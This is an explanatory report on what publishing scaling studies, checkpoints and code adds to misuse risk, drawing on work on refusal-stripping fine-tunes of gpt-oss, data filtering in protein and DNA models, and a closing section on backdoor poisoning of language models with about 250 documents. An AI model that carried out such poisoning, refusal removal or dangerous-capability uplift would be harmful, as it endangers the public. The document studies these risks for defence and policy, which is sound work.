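| Loss law, Gadre and colleagues | 100 | $200 |
| Benchmark law, Gadre and colleagues | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, whole project | 3,000 | $6,000 |
| *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, main law | 4,900 | $9,800 |
| Six largest test runs, Gadre and colleagues | about 87,000 | $174,000 |
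| Hyperparameter study by Li and colleagues | nearly 1,000,000 | $2 million |

The costs are only roughly comparable, because the chips differ and H800s may cost more than $2 per hour. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* gives a total cost of about $10,000, although multiplying the hours it reports by its hourly price gives $6,000.

A reader who wants to use a scaling law doesn't have to repeat all the work behind it. The large test runs show other researchers that the law works, but someone who already plans to train a large model can skip them and find out from that model. The configurations are harder to do without. A reader who has good ones can refit the loss law for a few hundred dollars, but one who has only the fitted constants may first have to repeat the search for good configurations.

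Refitting also takes less compute than it used to. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* recovered almost the same batch-size rule as Li and colleagues with only 28% of the training runs. In *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026) describe a program that starts with runs that need little compute, uses a statistical model to choose the next run worth doing, and predicts the results of the runs it skips. They report savings of 10 to 100 times compared with training every configuration.

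With 1% of the full study's compute, Jha and colleagues fitted a law whose loss predictions for a run of 10^25 FLOP differed from the full study's by 1.1% on average. With 10% of the compute, the difference was 0.04%. A 1% error can matter, since a 0.7% error was equivalent to about 20% of the compute in the example from Gadre and colleagues. Jha and colleagues tested their method by replaying collections of finished runs, so they have yet to show that it works as well in a new study. If it does, a published fit will save capable readers even less.

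### What 809 models show about shared progress

The estimates so far concern particular publications. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked instead at how much the whole field improved. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with estimates of their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

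ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the share of correct answers, corrected for guessing. The period term captures improvements that all developers shared, the developer term captures one company's advantages, and the remainder captures differences between individual models.

The period term is 0.692 higher for models from the second half of 2024 and early 2025 than for those released up to the third quarter of 2023. To get the same improvement from scale alone, a developer would have needed 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5 times as much compute. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain from shared progress.

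Compute mattered much more at the frontier. It accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Training compute rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 between the two. GPT-4.5's training compute is an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published it, but compute remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues excluded models with such estimates.

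Better methods saved more compute for developers who aimed for only modest performance. Among major developers, the compute needed for a corrected score of 15% fell about 50-fold, with shared progress and company-specific techniques contributing about equally. With smaller developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues warn that cheaper models also lower the cost of access for malicious actors, though not necessarily to the most advanced technology.

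These reductions don't measure the value of published research. "Shared" progress covers everything that improved across the field, including knowledge that spread through released models or staff changing jobs. The compute figures also count only the tokens used to train each model, so a small model that learned from a stronger one's outputs looks very efficient because the stronger model's training compute is left out. The switch from the Kaplan rule to the Hoffmann rule probably contributed little to the 7.5 figure, since the Hoffmann paper was already public when the period began.

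Much of the remaining variation came from techniques that a reader of public papers may not have. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times more efficiently than small developers did, and Microsoft used its compute about 60 times more efficiently. Even after accounting for the developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times more compute-efficient than those at the 10th.

### Where the two MIT studies pull apart

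Both studies come from researchers at MIT and share an author, Neil Thompson, but they suggest different answers about who benefits from progress. Gundlach and colleagues find that the most important gains grow with compute and so favour large developers. Mertens and colleagues find that better methods matter most below the frontier, where they let developers build useful models on small budgets.

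The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. A method can cut compute by the same factor for everyone and still explain little of the progress at the frontier, because frontier developers increased their compute by a much larger factor. The falling cost of a 15% score therefore doesn't prove that small developers got a larger compute-equivalent gain than frontier developers did.

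Mertens and colleagues also assume in their equation that shared progress multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. When they split the models from major developers into a smaller and a larger half, the coefficients suggest the opposite of their main message. The same conversion gives a gain of about 1.7 for the smaller models and about 51 for the larger ones. This would support Gundlach and colleagues, but each half has only 61 models, and the estimate for the smaller ones is not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

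The studies also cover different kinds of progress. Gundlach and colleagues tested model designs and training methods without varying the data, while the models studied by Mertens and colleagues benefited from better data, fine-tuning and learning from stronger models. Patel and Han (2026) show why this difference matters for small developers in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*. They trained models with public methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. At the largest budget, newer methods gave a 3.7-fold gain and newer data a 12-fold gain. Their annual estimate for both together implies a gain of about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the product of the separate gains.

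The change of scaling rule did not contribute to the 3.7 figure in this experiment, because Patel and Han chose the best split of compute separately for each combination. They measured performance on fairly easy tests and expect data quality to matter less for larger models. But the result suggests that someone training a small model gains far more from a good public dataset than from a better scaling law, which saves almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP.

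### Who saves the most

An individual training a model with 10^20 FLOP would need about 370 A100 chip-hours at the rate Gadre and colleagues reported, which would cost about $740 at $2 per chip-hour. Using the Hoffmann rule instead of the Kaplan rule would save about $130 of that. Copying hyperparameters and code may save the person much more working time, and they can benefit from cheaper small models without training anything.

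Following the Hoffmann rule instead of the Kaplan rule could save a criminal group about $52,000 on a training run of 10^22 FLOP. Such a run would cost about $74,000, and the gain of 3.4 at that size means the group could get the same performance for about $22,000. A group that can afford to rent chips but has nobody able to run a scaling study could not easily obtain this saving by itself. However, the comparison assumes that the group would otherwise have followed the Kaplan rule. A new paper that slightly improves on the Hoffmann rule would save much less.

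A company or mid-sized laboratory has more compute at stake, but its engineers can refit a scaling law themselves. Published results mainly save it the search for configurations and weeks or months of work on code. If it would otherwise have repeated a search of a few thousand chip-hours, it saves several thousand dollars in compute, plus the engineers' time. This could help it finish a model sooner, including one that others later misuse.

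A state or leading developer would waste the most compute by following a bad rule, but even a study as large as Li and colleagues' would cost around 1% or less of a training budget of hundreds of millions of dollars. Forethought adds that methods whose gains grow with compute become easier to notice as experiments get larger. The developers who would gain most from such a method are therefore also the most likely to find it without help.

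## What released models, code and training records add

Gadre and colleagues fitted their loss law with about $200 worth of chip time, but each of the largest models they released with it cost tens of thousands of dollars to train. Anyone can download those models for free. The code and training records that come with a scaling study save further work, including some that the scaling law doesn't help with.

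### What a checkpoint gives its user

A checkpoint works as soon as someone downloads it, and changing its behaviour takes far less compute than training it did. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used in the original training. Each run took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which an individual could easily pay for even if they could not pay for the original training.

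Most checkpoints from scaling studies are base models, so they have no refusal training to remove, but anyone who wants a helpful assistant has to train them to follow instructions.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. A developer who publishes the weights gives up these options. If researchers later discover that a released model has a dangerous skill, the developer can take down the download page but can't delete the copies people already have.

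### Open model suites

Some groups release families of models so that others can study how models change with size and training. EleutherAI's Pythia suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on two versions of the same text collection. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, released more material with its first OLMo models. *OLMo* (2024) lists one model with 1 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, the training code, every logged measurement and the full training text. The release also includes tools that show which text a model processed at each step.

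The institute's later models are much larger. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter version processed 5.5 trillion tokens in its first training stage. This took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 185 times as much as Gadre and colleagues used for their largest models. At the rate they reported, it would take roughly 4 million A100 chip-hours and cost $8 million. Users can also download copies of the model saved at earlier points. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists checkpoints from before training, after about 8.4 billion tokens, and at several later points up to the end of the first stage.

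Results from separate training stages can show effects that a scaling law leaves out. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on code after the first stage. A second stage, on selected data, raised these scores to 69.7 and 39.7 with only about 4% more tokens, whereas a scaling law that counts tokens but ignores their content would predict almost no change.

Other suites have many more models but much smaller ones. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 selections of text, which they call data recipes, using 14 model sizes and three random starting points for each recipe. Kricheli and colleagues released even more models, but training one of their largest size on 5 tokens per parameter would take less than one A100 chip-hour.

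| Suite | Models | Parameters | Released with the final models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 16 | 70 million to 12 billion | Intermediate checkpoints and training logs |
| First OLMo release | 3 | 1 billion and 7 billion | More than 500 intermediate checkpoints, code, logs, training text |
| Gadre and colleagues | 104 | 11 million to 6.9 billion | Code, configurations and all results |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 1,050 | 4 million to 1 billion | More than 30,000 checkpoints in total, training text, test results |
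| Kricheli and colleagues | about 1,900 | 5 million to 77 million | All checkpoints, training metrics, code |

The comparison of datasets may be the most useful part of these suites for someone who wants to train a small model. Patel and Han's experiments suggested that better data saves small developers more compute than better methods do. Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 data recipes, and a reader can look up which did best. Their 75 largest runs took about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost around $330,000 at the same rate.

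A reader with a new dataset can also test it with little compute. Magnusson and colleagues compared pairs of data recipes and found that the one that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. The smaller runs need about 2% of the compute of the larger ones. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried gave better decisions than these small runs for the same compute, so the released results are more useful than the formula for choosing data.

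### Code and records of failure

Training code includes many choices that a scaling law doesn't specify. Magnusson and colleagues used a program from the OLMo project that takes a model size and a token multiplier and produces a full training configuration, including the batch size and learning rate. Anyone with this program doesn't need to search for those settings, at least for similar models.

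Records of failed runs can help readers anticipate problems. Marin, an open laboratory, publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works. Its account of training a 32-billion-parameter model describes a loss that kept jumping during the first 2.7 trillion tokens. Several fixes failed before the team solved the problem by switching to a design with QK-Norm, which keeps certain values inside the model from growing too large. The team later discovered that questions from a mathematics benchmark had got into the training data and that its method of shuffling the data was faulty.

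Gadre and colleagues used a version of QK-Norm in 2024 because it made their small models less sensitive to the learning rate. The technique was therefore public before Marin needed it. Marin's record adds evidence of what can go wrong without it in a much larger model. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* gives short conclusions for many smaller choices, such as how to divide text into tokens, so readers don't have to repeat those experiments.

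This kind of information mainly helps companies and laboratories that can afford to train models with tens of billions of parameters. An individual or a criminal group would rarely get far enough to run into the same problems.

### Fitting new laws to other people's runs

Training records also let people fit scaling laws without training any models themselves. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected results from 485 published models in more than 40 families, with losses from 1.9 million training steps. They fit over 1,000 scaling laws to this data and released the whole collection. For some models that had not been released, they read the losses off figures in the papers. Withholding a model therefore doesn't keep its training losses private if the paper plots them.

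Using losses from the middle of a run as well as the end made the scaling laws much more accurate. This is surprising, because a partly finished run has the same mismatched learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues partly blamed for the Kaplan rule's mistake. Choshen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for the practice, but it worked well in their data once they dropped roughly the first 10% of each run.

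Choshen and colleagues also tested whether a developer with a new kind of model needs a new scaling law. They took the constants for model size from an earlier study and estimated the rest from a single training run. With checkpoints from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter version to within 1%. For Meta's OPT models, their prediction for the 175-billion-parameter version was off by 15% when based on a 30-billion-parameter model and by 37% when based on an 8.7-billion-parameter one. They consider an error of about 4% the best that can be expected, so errors this large would make the forecast useless for most decisions.

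Combining records can fill gaps in individual studies. Magnusson and colleagues trained all their models on 100 tokens per parameter, so their results alone can't separate the effect of model size from that of data. The collection from Choshen and colleagues ranges from about 0.9 to 4,284 tokens per parameter and easily passes the test that Kricheli and colleagues devised for this problem. But it mixes model families with different scaling-law constants, so a reader can't treat it as one large experiment.

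Old records can also become more useful as methods improve. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reanalyzed 245 runs from the Hoffmann study. It fitted a standard power law and a new formula to the runs with up to 4 billion parameters, then used each to predict the losses of the larger ones. The power law's predictions were off by 1.34% on average, and the new formula's by 0.79%.

Software can do part of this work, so a reader needs less statistical skill than before. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes a neural network that extends a partly observed scaling curve and estimates the uncertainty. Its test data included 192 curves from the collection by Choshen and colleagues. Current AI agents can also easily write the short program needed to fit a standard law to a downloaded table. The records still limit how relevant the result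 is, because they mostly contain loss on general text and scores on ordinary benchmarks.

### How far OpenAI could push gpt-oss

A released model's danger depends partly on what a skilled attacker could modify it to do. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

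The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a chip budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. Further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without harming its general ability. They then trained it on biology using specialist datasets, a web browser and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into practice systems.

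The main comparison was with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open-weight model at the time.

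The cybersecurity training helped very little. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model still did worse than o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools. OpenAI had already trained these skills extensively.

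This suggests that narrow fine-tuning can't easily make up for weak general ability. An attacker who started with a research checkpoint, such as a 6.9-billion-parameter base model from a scaling study, would have a much larger gap to close. The evidence comes from only one model, though, and Wallace and colleagues note that more varied data or better tools might have made the attacker's model more capable.

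OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold. The company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached it in the tests. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

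OpenAI released the original gpt-oss models and a general description of the experiment, but kept the fine-tuned versions private. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models in the same way, so their comparison probably overstates how far ahead the fine-tuned gpt-oss was.

### Removing knowledge before training

Training a model to refuse leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, so an attacker who removes the refusals can get at it. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether leaving that knowledge out of the training data gives better protection. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents about dual-use biology, meaning research with both beneficial and harmful applications.

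A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In one version of the filter, a second program then checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back in the data. The strictest version removed 8.4% of documents from the main training data and 9.4% from the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

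O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public test of knowledge related to biological threats. Its questions are not themselves dangerous, and many were too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also used a version that hid the choices. The filtered models scored at about chance on the version with hidden choices. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

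The filtered models also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues caution that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that the public test and the text that goes with it cost more than $200,000 to make.

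Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information that someone included in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. Filtering also appears not to prevent behaviour that needs no specialist knowledge, such as producing abusive text.

OpenAI had tried a weaker form of the same idea when it trained gpt-oss, filtering hazardous text and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut, and found no clear difference in biology. Reducing the amount of such text may therefore achieve much less than removing nearly all of it, although the two models may differ in other ways.

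O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models, including the one trained on unfiltered data, but withheld the documents they had removed. Researchers running a scaling study could filter their own data with similarly little compute. They would have to filter it before training the small models, because a scaling law fitted to models trained on unfiltered text might not describe models trained on filtered text.

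### When stronger models are already public

O'Brien and colleagues said they released their models partly because comparable open-weight models were already more capable. The same argument applies to most research checkpoints, since a malicious user has little reason to choose a weak model when a better one is free.

By late 2026 the free alternatives were very strong. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model available to the public scored 368.

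Open-weight models were further behind in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, identifies GLM-5.3 as the best of them. AISI had earlier tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11, then stalled. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 also produced working attacks on a widely used web browser in a controlled test.

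Compared with these models, a 6.9-billion-parameter base model trained on 138 billion tokens offers essentially nothing to someone who wants to misuse a general model, and the models from Kricheli and colleagues offer even less.

People with modest hardware have better options than small research models. They can't run the largest open-weight models themselves, since Amazon Ergo, the leading US one, has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would need 2.2 terabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. But they can rent access to large open-weight models, and AISI estimated that a long attack simulation with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. People who want to run a model privately can choose from small open-weight models that companies have trained much more heavily than a typical research checkpoint. As O'Brien and colleagues recognised, a small research checkpoint should be compared with those models.

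The argument fails for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability, because no equally good alternative is public yet. An overall ranking can hide such a case, since a model might be weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro on average but better than every other open-weight model at one dangerous task.

Comparing each release only with earlier models can also miss risk that builds up gradually. Suppose each new release scores 3 points higher than the best earlier one, which is within the uncertainty of many tests. Every developer could truthfully say that its model adds little, yet after ten releases the best public model would be 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute risk. Few scaling studies raise this problem, because their models are much less capable than the best open-weight models.

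Models trained on unusual data need a separate comparison, because a general ranking is a poor guide to specialist skills. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* had similar general ability but very different knowledge of one subject. A small model trained on rare technical documents, or on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, could do something that much stronger general models cannot. If leading developers began to filter dangerous subjects thoroughly out of their training data, even an ordinary unfiltered research checkpoint might become a better starting point than their models for work on those subjects.

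Code and training records remain useful even when stronger models are public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full data recipe required by a standard definition of open-source AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a capable model that people can download and use, but a company building its own model will learn more from OLMo or Marin about data, settings and attempted fixes that failed.

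## Scaling studies of dangerous capabilities

Most scaling laws predict loss on ordinary text, which is only loosely connected to any particular harm. Some studies involve more hazardous material. Biologists train models on protein and gene sequences, which can include those of viruses, and security researchers have measured how many corrupted documents it takes to tamper with models of different sizes. Such results could help someone who already has a specific harm in mind.

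### What protein and DNA models learn to predict

Proteins are chains of 20 common kinds of amino acids, and DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotides. Researchers write both as strings of letters and train a model to predict letters it has not seen. A model that guessed evenly would have a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 on nucleotides and ln 20 ≈ 3.00 on amino acids. A lower loss means the model has learned some of the patterns in natural sequences.

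*Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) compares a model that reads amino acids directly with two that use learned tokens. For each, it takes six finished training runs and fits this law:

L = A × C^(−α)

Unlike the laws for text, this one has no irreducible loss term, E, so it predicts that enough compute would bring the loss to zero. That can't happen if natural sequences are partly unpredictable. The law may fit the measured range well and still predict too low a loss for a much larger model.

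Researchers disagree about how much protein models gain from scale. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025), several studies found that loss closely follows a power law and that existing models still look undertrained, so larger runs should keep helping. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) found diminishing returns and a plateau. Its 35-million-parameter model predicted sequences about as well as the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2. If that result holds, better scaling rules for proteins could save small laboratories a lot of compute, whereas the Hoffmann rule for text mainly helped developers with large budgets.

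The company EvolutionaryScale trained its protein model ESM3 at three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2025) shows test loss falling as training compute rises. Training the largest model took more than 10^24 FLOP, similar to the first training stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* adds that larger versions of the model also solved harder design problems, such as building a protein around atoms in specified positions.

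None of these curves measures danger. A model can write a sequence that looks natural but doesn't work, because a genome also has to replicate and, in the case of a virus, suit its host. *From prompts to genomes* makes this distinction between fluency and feasibility. For example, scientists at the Arc Institute, a US research organisation, used their Evo models to design viruses that infect only bacteria. They selected 285 designs from about 700,000 and made the DNA for them, and 16 (about 6%) produced working viruses, as The New York Times (2026) reported.

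### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The makers of ESM3 and Evo 2 both removed some viral data before training the models they released. EvolutionaryScale released the weights of only the 1.4-billion-parameter ESM3, so readers could see that larger models did better but could not download the largest one. According to *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

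The Arc Institute was more open, making public both its training data and Evo 2, which it released in February 2025 in versions with 7 and 40 billion parameters. It had excluded from the data viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The institute's account, *Evo 2*, published a year later, reports that the model is worse at predicting human viruses as a result, and that its attempts to generate the relevant viral proteins were "effectively random". By then people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from one site. The institute acknowledged that more capable future models will need further safety work.

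Those checks covered the model as the institute released it. Other researchers then trained it further on the kind of data its makers had left out. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* found that this partly restored the missing predictive ability, including for viruses that were not in the added data. The recovery was limited. On one harder prediction task, the retrained model scored 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that some excluded knowledge came back quickly. It suggests that the original model may already contain some of the relevant information despite the filtering.

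In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe how an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to repeat the earlier finding. They note that training code published in the meantime had made this easier. They still consider the risk from Evo 2 low, because other public models already do better on some of the tasks that matter for misuse. They sent a draft to AI companies, government institutes and biosecurity experts and offered to delay publication.

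These results are less encouraging than those from *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered language models resisted long fine-tuning on the missing subject. DNA models and language models differ in many ways, so the comparison is loose. But viral sequences are public and already in the form a DNA model learns from, which probably makes the gap left by filtering easier to fill.

Removing viral data also hinders defenders. EvolutionaryScale mentions that the companies BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an earlier ESM model on coronavirus proteins and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization named them. The later studies weakened Evo 2's safeguard in the same way, by fine-tuning an open model on viral data.

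### Why data may matter more than compute

Scaling laws mostly help people save compute, but compute is often a small part of the cost of a biological model. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The database of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. A compute-equivalent gain of 3.7, the figure for switching from the Kaplan rule to the Hoffmann rule, would save only about $36,000 of the $50,000.

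Engineering is not always a large obstacle either. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months. This leaves data as the most likely bottleneck, though Righetti and colleagues are unsure how broadly that applies. Some narrow but harmful tasks might need little data, and training compute for leading biological models is growing two- to fourfold a year, so savings on compute will matter more in future.

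### Graded access to data and models

If data is the scarce input, controlling new datasets may work better than withholding a scaling law. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of Biosecurity Data Levels that would keep most data open. To use the most worrying new datasets, researchers would have to prove their identity and get approval for their planned work. This system couldn't withdraw sequences that are already public, so it would do little about the weakness in Evo 2's safeguard.

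*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the US non-profit NTI, applies a similar idea to the models. It would sort tools by risk and set checks for each level on who the user is and whether their purpose is legitimate. Managed access also lets a provider see how people use a tool. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) calls for managed access to biological data, partly because US data sits in separate collections that don't work together, which holds back research as well as security.

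For now, developers largely make these decisions themselves. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the data-level proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is risky, so developers make their best guess. Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that developers tested fewer than 2.5% of biological models for safety before releasing them. ESM3 and Evo 2 were among the exceptions.

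Some researchers already restrict access voluntarily. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes using Evo 2 defensively, to search genetic samples for signs of danger. The researchers published their findings but kept the code and data private, and they review requests for access.

The obvious objection to data access controls is that they could delay urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposed data levels would have worked in the first days of the outbreak, when researchers worldwide needed the new virus's sequence immediately. An approval process that takes weeks could do more harm in an emergency than it prevents in normal times. Any workable system would need a fast exception and someone with the authority to grant it.

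### Is laboratory skill the real limit?

Some biologists doubt that models matter much, because a person with a design still has to obtain materials and carry out difficult laboratory work. People learn much of that work through practice rather than from instructions.

The best evidence for this view is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading language models from mid-2025 with the usual safety filters switched off. In the group with the models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

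The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, because only nine people finished the core tasks. People with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small disadvantage and more than a doubling.

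*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, found large gains when novices used language models for written questions, coding and other tasks that need no laboratory. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial took place a few months later, so high test scores did not carry over directly to laboratory work. But current models are much stronger than those in the trial, so its result may already be out of date.

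The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases Anthropic disclosed in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases are evidence of interest in such help, but they don't show that anyone succeeded.

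The discussion so far concerns general language models and mostly novices. Protein and DNA models are more useful to people who already have laboratory skills. The objection that attackers lack those skills is therefore strong for an individual or a typical criminal group, but much weaker for a state programme with trained staff. Such a programme would probably gain more from rare data than from a published scaling law.

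### How many corrupted documents it takes

The second kind of hazardous scaling study concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a developer's training text. One aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models are safer. If the share is p, the number of corrupted tokens needed is:

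P = p × D

At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, P = 20pN, so a model ten times larger would need ten times as much corrupted text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The corrupted documents were designed to plant a fairly harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish.

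The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents needed if the attacker must control 0.1% of the data | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
| Documents that were enough in the experiment | 250 | 250 |
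| Share of the training data | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

The second row uses a share from earlier work and assumes documents of the same average length as those in the experiment. The number of documents hardly depends on the size of the model or its data, so the exponent in a scaling law would be close to zero.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models and when they continued training a partly trained Pythia model with a different backdoor. Because Pythia's checkpoints are public, they did not have to train that model from the beginning.

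The experiments leave important gaps. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. A backdoor that produces gibberish is also simpler than one that makes a model write insecure code. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted at this early stage survive later safety training.

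### Why the researchers published the result

Souly and colleagues acknowledged that their paper could encourage people to try such attacks. They said they published it anyway because this type of attack was already in the literature, they had not demonstrated one that works from start to finish on a realistic model, and they withheld their code and data. They also argued that defenders have the advantage of moving second, since an attacker has to plant the documents in advance and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

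Anthropic added that getting any chosen text into a developer's training data is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents, and the paper doesn't help with that. The UK AISI said it aimed to raise awareness so that others would protect their models.

The argument about moving second is only partly convincing. A developer can inspect its data, but 250 documents in 260 billion tokens are very hard to find, and the researchers call for defences that work against so few. The old assumption may also have discouraged some attackers, and the paper removes that deterrent. But developers who believed that size protected their models had little reason to look for the weakness, and they couldn't fix it without knowing about it.

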